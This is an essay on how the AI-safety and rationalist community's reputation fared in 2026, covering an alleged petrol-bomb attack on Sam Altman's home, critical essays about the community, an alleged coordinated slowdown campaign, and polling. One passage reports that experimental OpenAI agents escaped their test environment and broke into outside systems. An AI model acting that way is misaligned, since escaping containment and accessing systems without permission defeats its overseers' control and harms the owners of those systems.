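Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb over the fence of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco early on 10 April 2026. They say he also went to OpenAI's headquarters and told the guards that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports prosecutors' claims that he had written about his opposition to AI companies and was carrying a list of executives' names and addresses.

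The man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. He had been working in a pizzeria and attending a community college. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and attributed his actions to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, Ward accuses prosecutors of inflating a vandalism case to please a billionaire. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called it a targeted attack and said she had the evidence to prove it.

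Police also considered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. In July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though Ward was not seeking this at the time. She said he had been acutely psychotic. He still faced state and federal charges, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

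The attack raised a practical problem for activist groups such as PauseAI. A group can forbid any talk of violence on its Discord server and expel people who break the rule. This policy gives members a clear standard and lets the group show reporters what it tolerates, but it works best against people who announce their intentions. If Ward's description of Moreno-Gama is right, a moderator reading his public arguments for peaceful measures would have had no reason to remove him.

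Another drawback of expulsion is that moderators, and friends who might have argued with the expelled member, can no longer see what he writes. If someone seems to be in crisis or names a target, a private conversation or a call to the police could do more good than a ban. But volunteers on a chat server can't easily tell whether someone is in despair or planning violence, and reporting everyone who sounds desperate about AI would drive away people who came to talk about that despair.

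Companies have also struggled to judge which threats are serious. In *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ*, Dellinger (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that technology executives had hired more guards since the attack. When Anthropic's customer-support chatbot would not let a man in Oklahoma speak to a person, he told it he would come to the office with his pistol. Anthropic reported him and police visited him, but Dellinger saw little sign that people like him posed a real threat.

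The body bags in Dellinger's headline came from two groups protesting against technology companies' work for the American military. The protest had no evident connection with fears of human extinction. A passer-by, or an executive already worried about his safety, could easily attribute such a protest, a petrol bomb and a PauseAI leaflet to a single angry movement.

Most organised protest over AI risk has been peaceful. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) looks at the movement's tactics in December, when Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. The article describes a gap between how urgent advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. This gap can equally be a sign of restraint as of the insincerity critics sometimes see in it, and a movement whose members believed that the end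 justified anything would be much more frightening.

### The essays of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought the community more attention than any of these events. Coxon, who had worked on training large models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than a hundred million views within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and estimated the chance of this happening within a decade at more than one in ten.

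Eight days later, a software engineer published *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a long essay about where such beliefs come from. Duncan argues that the public cannot judge the warning without knowing the people who give it, and that their subculture has produced abusive experiments, race science and sympathy for autocracy. He connects the Zizians, Yudkowsky's fan fiction and workshops that former participants call coercive.

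He also describes a winter ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly 500 people sat as the chandeliers dimmed one by one. Raymond Arnold, the LessWrong moderator, told them in a breaking voice that he didn't think humanity was going to make it. Duncan presents this as religion. Arnold would partly accept that, since he has described himself as a kind of village priest. But people also gather to sing about real dangers, so the ceremony doesn't show whether Arnold is right about AI.

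Duncan is more careful than his title suggests. He describes these people as a social scene in which friendships, romances and grants overlap, "not a secret society coordinating over dinner". Ahmed and colleagues found something close to this in their academic study. The overlap is a reason for outsiders to check the community's claims for themselves, but not to reject them unchecked. Coxon spent three years doing the technical work, and his evidence about what his colleagues believed does not depend on anybody's private life.

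*AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) goes much further. Gyges considers Yudkowsky's circle the true centre of AI safety and everyone else in the field, in effect, a smokescreen for it. On this view, a researcher who denies being influenced by Yudkowsky is helping to hide the influence, so no denial could count against the theory. Recruitment figures can still be evidence against it. In Open Philanthropy's survey, far more people named 80,000 Hours than Yudkowsky's writing as an important influence, even though a funder close to the movement had chosen the respondents, which if anything should have raised Yudkowsky's share.

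Gyges has good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the companies. In 2023 Altman credited him with getting many people interested in advanced AI, helping DeepMind get funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The essay also quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, who mocks Yudkowsky's circle as a self-righteous sex cult. But in the same exchange Roon calls Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century" and a good man whose statements he takes seriously.

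The third attack was political. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation in the student-run Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. In July, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into outside systems. Within a week, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling on the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits helped organise the letter, and Wang links them to effective altruism through past jobs, donations, a conference talk and an EA Forum account.

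Much of this can be checked, and readers may reasonably want to know who pays for a campaign. But the letter openly credited both nonprofits, and its 1,300 signatories worked at the companies they wanted the government to slow down. In a small field, one would expect to find shared donors and old forum accounts whether or not anybody had made a plan. To show premeditation, Wang would need something like a message or a budget that predated the events. The quick response to the OpenAI incident shows that advocates were ready to use an opportunity, as trade associations and environmental groups usually are.

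### Measuring the damage

Polls about AI are a limited guide to the field's reputation. Dellinger cites an NBC News survey in which 26% of people had a positive view of AI, fewer than had a positive view of the American immigration enforcement agency. This is bad news for AI companies, but the figure doesn't measure opinions of the people who warn about AI, since someone can dislike the technology and also distrust its critics.

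A survey experiment could better measure how the Zizians affect trust in AI safety researchers. Researchers would show a random half of the respondents a factual paragraph about the Zizians and the other half a neutral one, then ask everyone how much they trust AI safety researchers and whether they support outside testing of AI systems. With about 1,100 people in each half, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in trust from 50% to 44%. Answers to the testing question would show whether people who trust the researchers less also reject the policy. The experiment would miss slower effects, such as a senator's adviser who stops returning researchers' calls.

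Recruitment figures are mixed. LessWrong gained many users in 2025, partly through chatbots, even though newspapers were writing about the Zizians from January onwards. But a site can gain thousands of curious visitors while losing a few experienced researchers who don't want to be associated with it. Some effective altruists have dropped the name "EA" but still promote the movement's projects, so the damage may be more to the name than to the work. The women's accounts of harassment published in 2023 could do a different kind of harm, because a reader deciding whether to move to Berkeley has good reason to worry about being treated the same way.

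Some people conclude that the field's reputation hardly matters, because public concern about AI risk grew in 2026 anyway. After Coxon's resignation, more than two dozen members of Congress called for action. Legislators had already introduced a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems two days after OpenAI disclosed the July incident, and neither response depended on the public liking rationalists.

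The field's bad reputation did not prevent the surge, but the surge came from events inside AI companies, and the people who drove it could speak as employees. Coxon had given up shares two months before they vested, which made it hard to accuse him of having a financial motive. An anonymous LessWrong user with the same opinion would not have had a hundred million readers. The field may have gained a hearing in 2026 mainly because the public did not associate its new messengers with the forums.

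Hostility also grew along with attention. Duncan addressed his essay to readers who had just heard about AI risk from Coxon, and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, called the affair a psychological operation. Opponents of AI safety had little to gain from looking up a researcher's old forum account until more people cared about the subject and legislators began drafting bills. Organisations that had been careful about their guest lists, complaints and funding then had less to explain.
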